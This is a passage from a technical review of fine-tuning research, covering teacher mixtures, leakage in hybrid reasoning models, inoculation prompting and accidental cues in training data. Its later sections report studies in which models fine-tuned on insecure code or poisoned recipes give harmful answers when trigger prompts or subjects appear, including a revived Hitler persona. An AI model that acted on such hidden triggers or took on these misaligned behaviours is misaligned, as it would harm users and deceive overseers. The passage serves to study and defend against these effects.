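The six baselines are ordinary SFT and five variants of it. At 7B, ordinary SFT raised the science score from 82.7 to 87.1 but lowered one mathematics score from 52.0 to 42.3. Fine-tuning on a mixture can therefore make a model worse overall, but we can't tell whether the teachers' disagreement caused these losses, because Jing and colleagues trained no comparison models on a single teacher or domain. The geometric mean also heavily penalises a large loss on one test. The worst 7B baseline had a low average largely because its coding score fell from 68.8 to 30.2.

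SoFT works mainly by keeping the model close to the original. Its models moved about a tenth as far from the original, measured by KL divergence, as those trained with ordinary SFT. Imitating the demonstrations more closely didn't improve results. At 1.5B parameters, SoFT closed 7.2% of the gap on demonstrated tokens and had the highest overall score, while the baseline that closed the most, 41.2%, scored below the original model.

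SoFT doesn't choose between teachers who disagree. Suppose a model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and half the demonstrations continue with A and half with B. With $\tau = 0.7$, the average target is about 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10. With ordinary SFT, it is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both leave A and B almost equally likely, but SoFT keeps some probability on C, which neither teacher used.

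### Separating parameters

In *Differential Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Towards Better Diverse Reasoning Abilities*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) change which parameters each task updates. They found that pooling reasoning datasets or training on them in sequence sometimes gave better results than training on each one alone and sometimes worse, so shared training both helped and caused conflicts.

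Yuan and colleagues' method first compares a fine-tuned model with its base model during inference to find the parameters that matter for each kind of reasoning. Some are exclusive, meaning they help one kind much more than the others. Others overlap between tasks, and changing these can help or hurt. The method then updates the exclusive and overlapping parameters differently, depending on which tasks the developer wants to combine. They report consistent improvements for Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B in both pooled and sequential training.

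This addresses interference, and could help if one teacher covers mathematics and another covers code. It can't resolve a direct conflict between two teachers' traces for the same prompt.

### How to test the two explanations

An experiment could separate disagreement from distance by training three students on the same problems. One would learn from teacher A's traces, one from teacher B's, and one from a mixture that assigns each problem to A or B at random, so that the topic doesn't reveal the teacher. If $S$ is a student's test score, the effect of mixing is

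$$D = S_{AB} - \tfrac{1}{2}(S_A + S_B)$$

The original student's average log-probability on the mixed traces is the average of its values for the two teachers. If distance alone causes the loss, $D$ should therefore be close to zero, provided scores fall roughly in proportion to distance. If disagreement does additional harm, $D$ should be clearly negative. Comparing the mixture with the better teacher, as Chaabane and colleagues did, can show a loss even when $D$ is zero. The traces would also need correct answers and similar lengths, and several runs with different random seeds would show whether a 2-point gap is larger than chance variation.

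Another useful experiment would use teachers that disagree with each other but are both close to the student. A researcher could make two copies of the student and use reinforcement learning to give them different styles, while checking that the original student still finds both kinds of trace likely. If the student did worse after training on the mixture than after training on either copy's traces, disagreement alone would be enough to cause harm. Zhang et al. and Huang et al. have tested the opposite case, a single distant teacher, and found large losses.

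Another test would be to name the teacher in each prompt. Huang and colleagues' system prompt helped with a single teacher, so an improvement on mixed data wouldn't by itself point to disagreement between teachers. The label would have to help the student trained on the mixture more than it helped the students trained on one teacher.

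## Long reasoning and short answers in one model

A hybrid model reasons at length or answers directly, depending on a control token, a short marker that the user or the software adds to the prompt. In thinking mode, the model writes a reasoning trace inside a marked block before answering. In direct mode, it leaves the block empty and gives a short solution, which may still show some working. Developers typically train both modes through SFT on demonstrations of each, with the matching token in each prompt.

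This makes hybrid training a clean test of how well a cue can separate conflicting targets. The same question is paired with perhaps 4,000 tokens of reasoning in one demonstration and a 400-token solution in the other, and only the mode token distinguishes the two cases. If reasoning still appears in direct mode, the model hasn't fully learned to follow the cue, and the two kinds of demonstration still interfere with each other.

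### How much reasoning leaks

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this leakage in Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model from Alibaba. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B averaged about 11,390 tokens per answer in thinking mode and about 4,060 in direct mode, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction model with no thinking mode, averaged about 1,730. The token therefore has a large but incomplete effect. Qwen3-8B's direct answers also contained reflection words common in reasoning traces, such as "wait" and "hmm", which the instruction model never wrote.

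Wang and colleagues then used another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to judge answers from Qwen3 models of three sizes. It detected reasoning outside the empty block in 92 to 100% of direct answers. It consistently detected none in the instruction model's answers, according to a follow-up by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Path-Lock Expert*.

Some of the extra length may reflect greater ability rather than leakage. Qwen3-8B solved 24% of the AIME problems in direct mode, while the older instruction model solved 7%. A model that gets further into a problem has more to write. At least one of the test prompts also included an instruction to reason step by step, which conflicts with the control token.

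A fairer comparison uses three copies of the Qwen2.5-7B base model that Wang and colleagues trained, one on 80,000 reasoning traces, one on 80,000 short solutions, and a hybrid on an 80,000-example mixture of the two. On MATH-500, the copy trained only on short solutions averaged 430 tokens and solved 53.1% of the problems. The hybrid in direct mode averaged 2,971 tokens and solved 77.4%, so the leaked reasoning helped but made answers about seven times as long. In thinking mode, the hybrid solved 86.1%, slightly below the 86.7% for the copy trained only on traces.

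The hybrid copy was trained on only about 36,000 short solutions, so part of the gap may come from having fewer of them. On AIME 2024, its direct answers averaged 854 tokens, which would mean almost no leakage on the harder test. But that length and the accuracy reported with it are identical to those of a different model in the study, so both figures may be copying errors.

### Four training choices

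To find out what affects leakage, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the traces, and the existing NuminaMath collection supplied the short solutions. The table shows the Qwen model's average token count in direct mode on MATH-500, with accuracy in parentheses. Before this training, the model averaged 609 tokens and solved 75.0% of the problems.

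| Training examples | Mixed, same questions in both modes | Mixed, different questions | Two-phase, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,214 (60.1) | 1,598 (54.3) | 871 (47.3) |
| 40,000 | 1,438 (62.1) | 943 (61.8) | 799 (43.5) |
| 80,000 | 1,086 (63.2) | 885 (56.1) | 640 (51.9) |
| 140,000 | 776 (63.9) | not tested | 586 (63.6) |

More data shortened direct answers considerably without lowering their accuracy. It also meant more training steps, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. The model had learned the cue on mathematics problems, and the improvement was much smaller on other subjects. On GPQA's science questions, direct answers still averaged 4,583 tokens after training on 140,000 examples, compared with 977 before any training.

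Using different questions for the two modes also made the Qwen model's direct answers shorter. This is slightly surprising, because when a question appears with both targets, only the token indicates which one to produce, so the model should learn to rely on it. One possible reason is that unpaired data contains about twice as many distinct questions for the same number of examples. Wang and colleagues describe accuracy as comparable, but it fell by 6 to 7 points at two of the three sizes. For Llama, pairing changed the average length by less than 50 tokens at every size.

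Raising the share of short solutions had a clearer drawback. With the total fixed at 80,000 examples, changing the ratio of traces to short solutions from 2:1 to 1:2 shortened direct answers on MATH-500 from 1,121 tokens to 761, but lowered thinking accuracy on AIME 2024 from 31.3% to 25.0%. At 1:4, accuracy fell to 20.6%. Each increase in short solutions removed traces, so the lower accuracy may come from less practice at reasoning rather than harm from the short solutions.

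In two-phase training, the model first learns from traces alone and then from a mixture of traces and short solutions. This gave the shortest direct answers in the table, but with up to 80,000 examples it also lowered direct accuracy by 11 to 19 points. The Qwen model's accuracy matched that of mixed training only at 140,000 examples. Even then, Llama gained little from the second phase, averaging 732 tokens instead of 781 and solving 50.8% of the problems instead of 57.7%.

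Every model in the table scored below the original 75.0% in direct mode. The NuminaMath solutions were probably poor training material for a model that already wrote better ones, much as a distant teacher's traces can harm a student model. Leakage can't explain the drop, since extra reasoning tends to raise accuracy.

### The final recipe

Wang and colleagues compare their final recipe, two-phase training on 140,000 examples, with mixed training on 80,000. Direct answers on MATH-500 shrank from 1,086 to 586 tokens, with accuracy almost unchanged, and the total number of reflection words fell from 5,917 to 522. The additional data accounts for 310 of the 500 tokens saved, and the second phase accounts for the other 190.

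The number of reflection words varies more between evaluations than answer length does. Another evaluation of the recipe found 1,535 reflection words, about three times as many, in answers of nearly the same average length.

The recipe did not preserve accuracy on every test. On MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test of science and mathematics, it shortened direct answers from 2,014 tokens to 957, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%. The original instruction model scored 66.3% with 427 tokens. The earlier hybrid model apparently scored high on direct answers because reasoning leaked into them, and the score fell when the leakage decreased.

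### Why the cue is hard to learn completely

Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning traces produce large, dense gradients that dominate mixed training and interfere with learning to answer briefly. Two-phase training would then help because the model learns how to reason before it learns when to reason. They call this the Interference Hypothesis and say they have not tested it.

In a mixture with five traces for every four short solutions, traces make up about 93% of the tokens if both have the average lengths that the two single-mode models produced. Traces could therefore dominate the updates even if the two gradients never opposed each other. Weighting each example equally, regardless of length, would help distinguish the effect of token share from that of conflicting gradients.

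The SFT loss also gives a model little reason to remove the last few leaks. Suppose that in direct mode it starts a full reasoning trace 5% of the time and otherwise writes the short solution perfectly. The average loss on a short demonstration is then

$$-\log 0.95 \approx 0.05 \text{ nats}$$

for the whole response. If a full trace is ten times as long as a short solution, though, that 5% raises the average length of direct answers by 45%.

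The results are consistent with a leak of this size. Under mixed training on 80,000 examples, direct answers to MATH-500 contained about 5% as many reflection words as thinking answers did. One direct answer in twenty could have switched completely to thinking mode, or many more could have contained a single "wait". We can't tell which from an average, and the two cases might need different remedies.

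### Varying the ratio and the order

In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) kept the number of traces fixed and varied the number of short answers. Their benchmark, Fusion Bench, has 1,500 traces for difficult problems and between 375 and 6,000 short solutions to school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which was already a hybrid model, with seven ratios and three schedules: traces first, short solutions first, or the two interleaved. They ran each combination three times.

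Averaged over schedules, thinking accuracy was 22.4% when traces outnumbered short solutions four to one and 19.9% when the ratio was reversed. A shortage of traces can't be the cause here, but the extra short solutions also meant more training steps. Thinking responses also became about a fifth shorter, so some of the brevity learned from the short solutions may have carried over into thinking mode.

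The three schedules' average scores differed by less than one percentage point in either mode, or about three of the 375 test questions. Interleaving had the best average in direct mode and tied for the best in thinking mode. Individual results varied without a clear pattern. Training on traces first gave the highest direct-mode score at one ratio, 73.7%, and the lowest at another, 64.0%.

These results don't contradict the advantage of two-phase training, because the second phase in Wang and colleagues' recipe still includes traces, while Cao and colleagues' sequential schedules end with only one kind of data. Fusion Bench also makes the cue easier to learn, because hard problems always come with traces and easy ones with short solutions. The low thinking scores are another reason for caution. Cao and colleagues chose problems that a 72-billion-parameter model nearly always solved, and Qwen3-4B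 solves about 60% of AIME problems in thinking mode, so a score near 20% suggests that many responses may have been cut off before reaching an answer.

### Separate parameters for each mode

If the modes interfere because they share parameters, giving each mode its own parameters should help. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Path-Lock Expert, by Wang and colleagues, duplicates every feed-forward block, using one copy for thinking mode and the other for direct mode. The control token selects one copy for the whole response. The model stores about 67% more parameters, but the computation per token stays the same.

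The effect on gradient conflict follows directly. Let $\phi$ be the parameters that both modes share and $\theta_T$ and $\theta_D$ the two sets of feed-forward parameters. A thinking example leaves $\theta_D$ unchanged, and a direct example leaves $\theta_T$ unchanged, so their gradients are

$$g_T = (g_T^{\phi},\; g_T^{\theta},\; 0), \qquad g_D = (g_D^{\phi},\; 0,\; g_D^{\theta})$$

and their inner product is $g_T^{\phi} \cdot g_D^{\phi}$. The two modes can still oppose each other in the attention blocks and other shared parts, but no longer in the feed-forward blocks.

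Wang and colleagues trained the model on 27,000 traces and 27,000 direct answers. A much larger Qwen3 model wrote the direct answers, and the researchers kept only correct ones that were short and free of reflection words. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, they compared this architecture with ordinary SFT using their earlier two-phase recipe. These are the direct-mode results:

| Test | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, Path-Lock | Tokens, SFT | Tokens, Path-Lock |
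|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 35.3 | 44.7 | 8,665 | 4,101 |
| MATH-500 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 1,040 | 702 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 46.0 | 45.9 | 2,514 | 736 |
| MMLU-STEM | 86.7 | 86.6 | 264 | 180 |

Direct answers became shorter on all four tests, with almost no loss of accuracy. In thinking mode, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 61.3%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary SFT. These results are good evidence that sharing feed-forward parameters contributes to leakage. However, direct answers on AIME still averaged 4,101 tokens, about the same as in the Qwen3-8B result that started this line of research.

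The gains for Qwen2.5-7B look larger, including a rise in direct accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.6% to 83.2%. Wang and colleagues state that the baseline used identical training data, but the baseline's scores on MATH-500 and MMLU-STEM match those of the final recipe in their 2025 study, which used different data. Much of the improvement could therefore come from better direct answers in the training set.

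The remaining leakage depends on the starting model. On AIME 2024, direct answers contained 0.02 reflection words on average when training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 0.39 when it started from the hybrid Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues suspect that the shared attention blocks retain reasoning behavior from earlier training. Harder training problems with longer traces also increased leakage slightly.

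### Starting from merged weights

SK Telecom, a South Korean company, trained the modes separately before combining them. According to SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), its 519-billion-parameter hybrid model began as two fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. One copy learned from 4.6 million reasoning examples and the other from 2.9 million ordinary instruction examples. The developers then took a weighted average of their parameters:

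$$\theta_{\text{init}} = 0.8\,\theta_{\text{think}} + 0.2\,\theta_{\text{direct}}$$

SK Telecom gave the reasoning copy a high weight to preserve its ability to solve difficult problems. The merged model performed reasonably well but sometimes confused the modes or failed to close its reasoning block. SK Telecom therefore fine-tuned it on prompts that each had both a reasoning trace and a direct answer. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using both versions of each prompt and penalizing malformed reasoning blocks.

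SK Telecom used the same prompts for both modes, but using different prompts for each mode worked best for Qwen2.5-7B in the controlled comparison. Wang and colleagues still used paired data in their final recipe because it let them build a larger dataset from the same questions. SK Telecom says that the extra fine-tuning greatly reduced formatting errors, but it gives no figures for those errors or for leaked reasoning, and no comparison with unpaired data. Its report shows that the recipe can produce a working hybrid model at a very large scale, but it doesn't show that merging or pairing reduces leakage.

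### Reinforcement learning brings reasoning back

A model can also lose the separation after learning it in SFT. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics in direct mode only, rewarding correct final answers. On 90 AIME problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the average number of reflection words rose from 1.3 to 13.

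Longer answers alone don't prove that the model was reusing its thinking mode, so Zhu and colleagues tested this by changing its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They identified eight directions in the activations that best captured the difference between the original model's two modes. When they replaced only the trained model's values along these directions with the original model's, accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model scored 18.9% in the same experiment, so the replacement removed 75% of the gain from training. Doing the same with eight directions chosen for their overall variation removed 22% of the gain.

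Another test multiplied the whole parameter change from training by a factor greater than one. Accuracy rose to as much as 72%, just below the original model's 74% in thinking mode. Up to half of the responses also contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, although the prompt had already closed that block. The marker appeared about 91% of the way through the response, almost exactly where it appears in thinking mode.

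The reward takes no account of style, but it can still favour reasoning. Training samples five responses to each question and gives response $i$ an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, $\bar r$ is the average reward of the five, and $s$ is their standard deviation. If only one response is correct, its advantage is 1.79 and each of the others gets $-0.45$. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Zhu and colleagues found that correct responses resembled thinking mode slightly more than wrong responses to the same question. A single training step moved the model's activations towards thinking mode, but not when they shuffled the advantages within each group.

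Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, found a similar effect with other training methods. They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B in direct mode, using reinforcement learning, SFT or a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. They then subtracted the average activations in direct mode from those in thinking mode to get a single direction. Adding this direction to the untrained models' activations reproduced 92 to 110% of the best accuracy gain from training.

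They also reversed each trained model's movement along the direction and measured how much of its gain disappeared. If $Y_0$ is the accuracy before training, $Y_1$ the accuracy afterwards, and $Y_1'$ the accuracy after the reversal, the leakage ratio is

$$\lambda = \frac{Y_1 - Y_1'}{Y_1 - Y_0}$$

For example, if training raises accuracy from 30% to 50% and the reversal lowers it to 38%, the ratio is 0.6. Across nine trained models that had improved and moved towards thinking mode, the ratio ranged from 0.42 to 0.79. Matched changes along a random direction had almost no effect, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. Liu and Honavar point out that the remaining gain isn't necessarily a new skill at answering directly, because one direction may not capture all of the leakage.

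This kind of leakage can happen without contradictory demonstrations. Reasoning makes correct answers more likely, so rewarding only correctness pushes a hybrid model away from short answers. To keep direct mode fast, developers would have to measure length as well as accuracy, or include length in the reward.

### One model or two

Qwen's developers released Qwen3 as a hybrid in April 2025 but abandoned that approach in July. "We decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode," they said in a statement reproduced by the cloud company Nebius (2025), adding that separate training would give the best quality. Qwen's documentation attributes the change to community input and further research. In *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking*, Junyang Lin, formerly of the Qwen team, writes that many customers wanted cheap, fast and easily controlled models for processing requests in bulk, and that separate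 models let the team concentrate on the problems of each mode.

These statements suggest that combining the modes had a drawback, but they don't show that leakage or conflicting data was responsible. Releasing separate models doesn't guarantee short answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a separately released model with no thinking mode, still reasoned at length on hard mathematics. It averaged 9,932 tokens on AIME 2024 and solved 63% of the problems, but it averaged only 445 tokens on GPQA-Diamond.

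Other developers have kept both modes in one model. Lin cites Anthropic, which introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a hybrid and publicly argued for an integrated design. Liu and Honavar list DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 4 and Kimi K2.5 among more recent hybrids and note that OpenAI and Anthropic now let users choose among several levels of reasoning effort.

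## Labelling demonstrations so the model can tell them apart

A developer can resolve a direct conflict by adding a cue that identifies the source of each demonstration. In the earlier example, with 70 demonstrations of response A and 30 of response B, the average loss could not fall below 0.611 nats. Suppose the developer writes "Source 1" before the prompt in every demonstration of A and "Source 2" in every demonstration of B. A model can then learn to give each response a probability close to 1 after its label, so the lowest possible loss falls to zero. The two behaviours are now compatible because each depends on a different label, but they can still interfere with each other, as happens with the control tokens of hybrid reasoning models.

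Most users write prompts without a label, and no demonstration shows the model how to respond to those. Its response therefore depends on how it generalises from labelled prompts.

Developers tried labels in pretraining first. Korbak and colleagues (2023) and Maini and colleagues (2025), both cited in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), added descriptive tags to pretraining text and found that this could improve a model's later behaviour. If the tags mark quality, a developer can ask for better text by putting the high-quality tag in the prompt, much as some preference methods put the desired preference there. Tan and colleagues instead label the behaviour they don't want and leave the label out when the model is in use.

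### Spanish and French answers

In inoculation prompting, the label is a plain instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues tested it on short mathematics problems in English, with half of the solutions in Spanish and half in French. Nothing in the prompts indicated which language to use. After fine-tuning on this mixture, GPT-4.1 answered ordinary chat questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%, fairly close to the even split in the data.

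They then added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half and left the French half unchanged. The resulting model reliably answered in French when it had no system prompt. When they labelled only the French half instead, the model answered in Spanish. A similar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with German and Spanish, had the same outcome, and the model gave the unlabelled language a high probability after fewer than 50 training steps.

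Frequency matching explains much of this. Once the Spanish half is labelled with a system prompt, every demonstration without a system prompt is in French. The test questions have no system prompt either, so a model that matches the frequencies separately for each kind of prompt will answer them in French.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. Every response was in Spanish and in capital letters, and every prompt carried the Spanish label, so no demonstration showed what to do without it. GPT-4.1 still learned to answer in English, often in capitals, although the label also weakened its learning of capitals somewhat. For Qwen, the result depended on the test prompt. When the system prompt asked it to be a helpful assistant and to be concise, 75% of its answers were in capitalised English, compared with only 35% without the request to be concise. Inoculating against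 capitals worked better, and at least 96% of the answers were in ordinary lower-case Spanish under both prompts.

### Why a label limits what the model learns

Tan and colleagues suggest that prompting for a behaviour makes it less surprising to the model, so training on it changes the model less. The SFT gradient could explain this, because its strength is proportional to $1-p$ for a response with probability $p$. Suppose a model would answer an English question in Spanish with probability 0.01. The gradient from a Spanish demonstration then has a relative strength of 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.95, the strength falls to 0.05, and there is less change to carry over to prompts without the instruction. Capital letters remain surprising, so the model still learns to use them.

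Some of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, the earlier finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gives harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. When Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, these answers became much rarer, although the model still wrote insecure code. A prompt that described a habit of writing subtle errors also worked. A very similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not the errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. The prompt's wording therefore matters, as the explanation predicts.

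The best test changed what a prompt meant to the model while keeping its words the same. Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen to speak German when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German responses only:

- With "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt, the model began speaking German as Bob too.
- With "You are Alice", it continued to speak Spanish as Bob.
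- When they skipped the first stage, "You are Alice" gave no protection, and the model spoke German as Bob.

The name limited the spread of German only after the model had learned to expect German from Alice. A version that paired Alice with capitals and Bob with Spanish gave less clear results, because Alice's name had a weaker effect than a direct instruction to use capitals.

A prompt's meaning doesn't explain every result. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 came to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers written by a copy of itself that preferred owls. A prompt about hating owls prevented this, but a prompt about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model in this case learns the prominence of the word "owl".

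### Whether any fixed prompt would do

A model may also tie everything it learns to whatever prompt is always present in training. Riché and Warncke (2026) called this conditionalization and tested for it in seven experimental set-ups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They replaced the inoculation prompt with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus's spin. In most set-ups, some of these sentences suppressed at least one of the behaviours in the data, occasionally as much as real inoculation did. The irrelevant sentences had no such effect in the experiment with Spanish and capitals.

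Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted behaviour along with the unwanted one. Replacing the single prompt with thousands of rephrasings usually restored the wanted behaviour, but in most cases the unwanted behaviour returned too. These experiments used one training run per condition, so small differences between prompts may be due to chance. Riché and Warncke conclude that inoculation is a real effect, but that simple dependence on the training prompt explains some of the results, and that how much it explains varies with the set-up.

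They also point out that a prompt can ask for exactly what the data demonstrate. The model then has almost nothing left to learn, so a drop in the unwanted behaviour shows only that training had little effect. This also follows from the argument about surprise, since the gradient shrinks for every part of a response that the prompt already makes likely.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compares inoculation prompts with placebo prompts, the control that Riché and Warncke recommend. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2 or 0.3%, and prompts that asked for the unwanted behaviour protected the models better than placebo prompts did.

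A label can also suppress a behaviour without teaching the model a replacement. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines models that agree with users' false claims when they should correct them. Inoculation rarely led to genuine corrections. The mixture of Spanish and French avoids this problem because the unlabelled half shows the model what to do instead.

### Misaligned answers behind a cue

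If a label confines a behaviour to certain prompts, the behaviour is still in the model, and other prompts may bring it out. The same can happen without any deliberate label, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found when they mixed insecure code with benign chat. Other researchers had proposed such mixing as a remedy for emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with different shares of insecure code and asked each model eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as how to make money quickly. They asked the questions once with no system prompt and once with a system prompt that told the model to write its answer inside a Python string, a format that resembles the training code. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

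| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, coding format | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, coding format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

On the standard questions, both models looked aligned or nearly so even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. In the coding format, between a fifth and a third of the answers were misaligned when insecure code made up only 20% of the data, and some were still misaligned at 5%.

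Mixing in more chat reduced these rates surprisingly little. For GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered the rate in the coding format by less than 3 percentage points. Frequency matching could explain this, because few of the chat prompts look like coding tasks, so nearly all the demonstrations in that format are insecure whatever the overall mixture. Adding data changes the frequencies only for prompts that resemble the added data. The averages also hide that, on some questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code.

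The subject of a prompt can act as a cue too. Dubiński and colleagues built a dataset of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After training on a version in which 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions mentioned the sea or fishing, some answers were misaligned, including 8.7% of replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of replies about making quick money in the maritime industry. These rates are much lower than with insecure code, but the model had linked the subject to a general tendency to cause harm, not just to poisonous recipes.

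Training on benign data afterwards removed most of the effect, but not all of it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 benign chat examples. With the full 10,000, 0.41% of answers in the coding format were misaligned, or roughly ten out of 2,400. That was about ten times the rate without the cue. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in that format.

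### Prompts that undo inoculation

Inoculated models have the same weakness. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against five sets of harmful advice. With no system prompt, 1.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 48.1% under the inoculation prompt. That prompt explicitly tells the model to be malicious, so in some of these answers it may simply have been following the instruction.

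Obedience can't explain the milder triggers. Dubiński and colleagues found that a GPT-4.1 model inoculated on insecure code gave misaligned answers when the system prompt called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so. In another experiment, they used the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to inoculate GPT-4.1 against a dataset that makes it claim to be Adolf Hitler when a question has a particular format. Without inoculation, models gave Hitler as their name in 31% of responses to questions in that format. Most inoculated models almost never did, except when the training prompt was restored, and then they did so nearly every time. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in many responses. The results varied widely between training runs, and when the inoculation prompt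 was worded differently, only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

Kwon and colleagues asked why only some prompts are triggers. For each test prompt, they recorded the model's internal state just before it began to answer and compared it with the average state during inoculated training. In the 7B model, the rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. For a model inoculated against writing in capitals, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. This fits the formula from Ren and Sutherland, in which training on one prompt affects another to the extent that the model processes them alike. The evidence is only correlational because Kwon and colleagues didn't change the internal states to see whether the behaviour also changed.

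Two changes to the training data weakened the triggers. One was to use on-policy responses, which are written by the model being trained. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When Qwen3-32B wrote the training answers, 21.6% of the trained model's answers to the eight general questions were misaligned under the training prompt. That fell to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 wrote the training answers itself, and similar or opposite prompts no longer had any effect. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

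The other change is to include reasoning traces, in which the model often explains that the user wants a wrong answer. Under the training prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment was 18.4% after training on ordinary off-policy responses and 3.1% after training on responses with reasoning. When the researchers kept the reasoning model's responses but deleted the traces, it was 6.3%. The traces therefore account for about 3 points of the improvement, and the rest came from something else about those responses or their format.

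These differences may help explain why inoculation has worked better in practice than in some of these tests. Dubiński and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic's researchers that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning with on-policy data and reasoning traces. But those evaluations didn't include the training prompt, so they don't measure how much misalignment that prompt would bring back.

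### Cues that nobody intended

Nobody in the experiment with insecure code and chat wrote a label, yet the format of the coding prompts worked like one. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain many such accidental cues, because each pooled dataset has its own subjects and style. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced several of them in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all of its training data:

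| Feature of the prompt | What the training data contain | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | About 2,000 uses, 85% of them in one coding dataset | Writes code that nobody asked for |
| Mathematical typesetting commands | Common in one mathematics dataset, where 65% of answers call a software tool | Invents results from a tool it can't use |
| A mathematics problem in two parts | 93% of answers end with "I hope it is correct" | Adds the phrase to its own answers |
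| A question about when someone invented something | About 250 examples, all rejecting a false claim | Rejects true claims as well |

For example, the data include a question asking when James Watt invented the airplane, with the answer that he didn't. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the trained model denied that Franklin had invented it. The developers wanted the model to check the claim, but the phrasing alone predicted the right response in all of these examples, so the loss did not favor checking the claim over relying on the phrasing.

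To test whether the data caused this, Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these examples. The models rejected fewer true claims when the researchers removed examples of rejection, and also when they added questions containing true claims phrased in the same way. All of the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims. The closing phrase in mathematics answers also became more or less common as the researchers changed how often it appeared in training.

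Accidental cues can distort test scores as well. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of the data-extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training data, which usually call for a short answer. The model used 70% fewer tokens on average, often giving a single word with no reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, barely changed. A training mixture can therefore seem to have damaged a model's reasoning when the test prompts have only triggered the answer style of one source in the mixture.

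Later training stages didn't reliably remove these habits. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues couldn't predict which. The habits also appeared in versions of Tülu 3 with up to 405 billion parameters.

Commercial models have similar faults. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Outsiders can't inspect its training data, so they can only guess at the cause. Murray and colleagues found such cases with an automated search that repeatedly combines features of earlier prompts that led to failures. It found some misplaced behaviour in all seven models they tested. Because the search looks for failures, its success rate is a poor guide to how often users would encounter them, but a developer could use the search to find cues that trigger failures before releasing a model.

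### Labelling most of the data but not all of it

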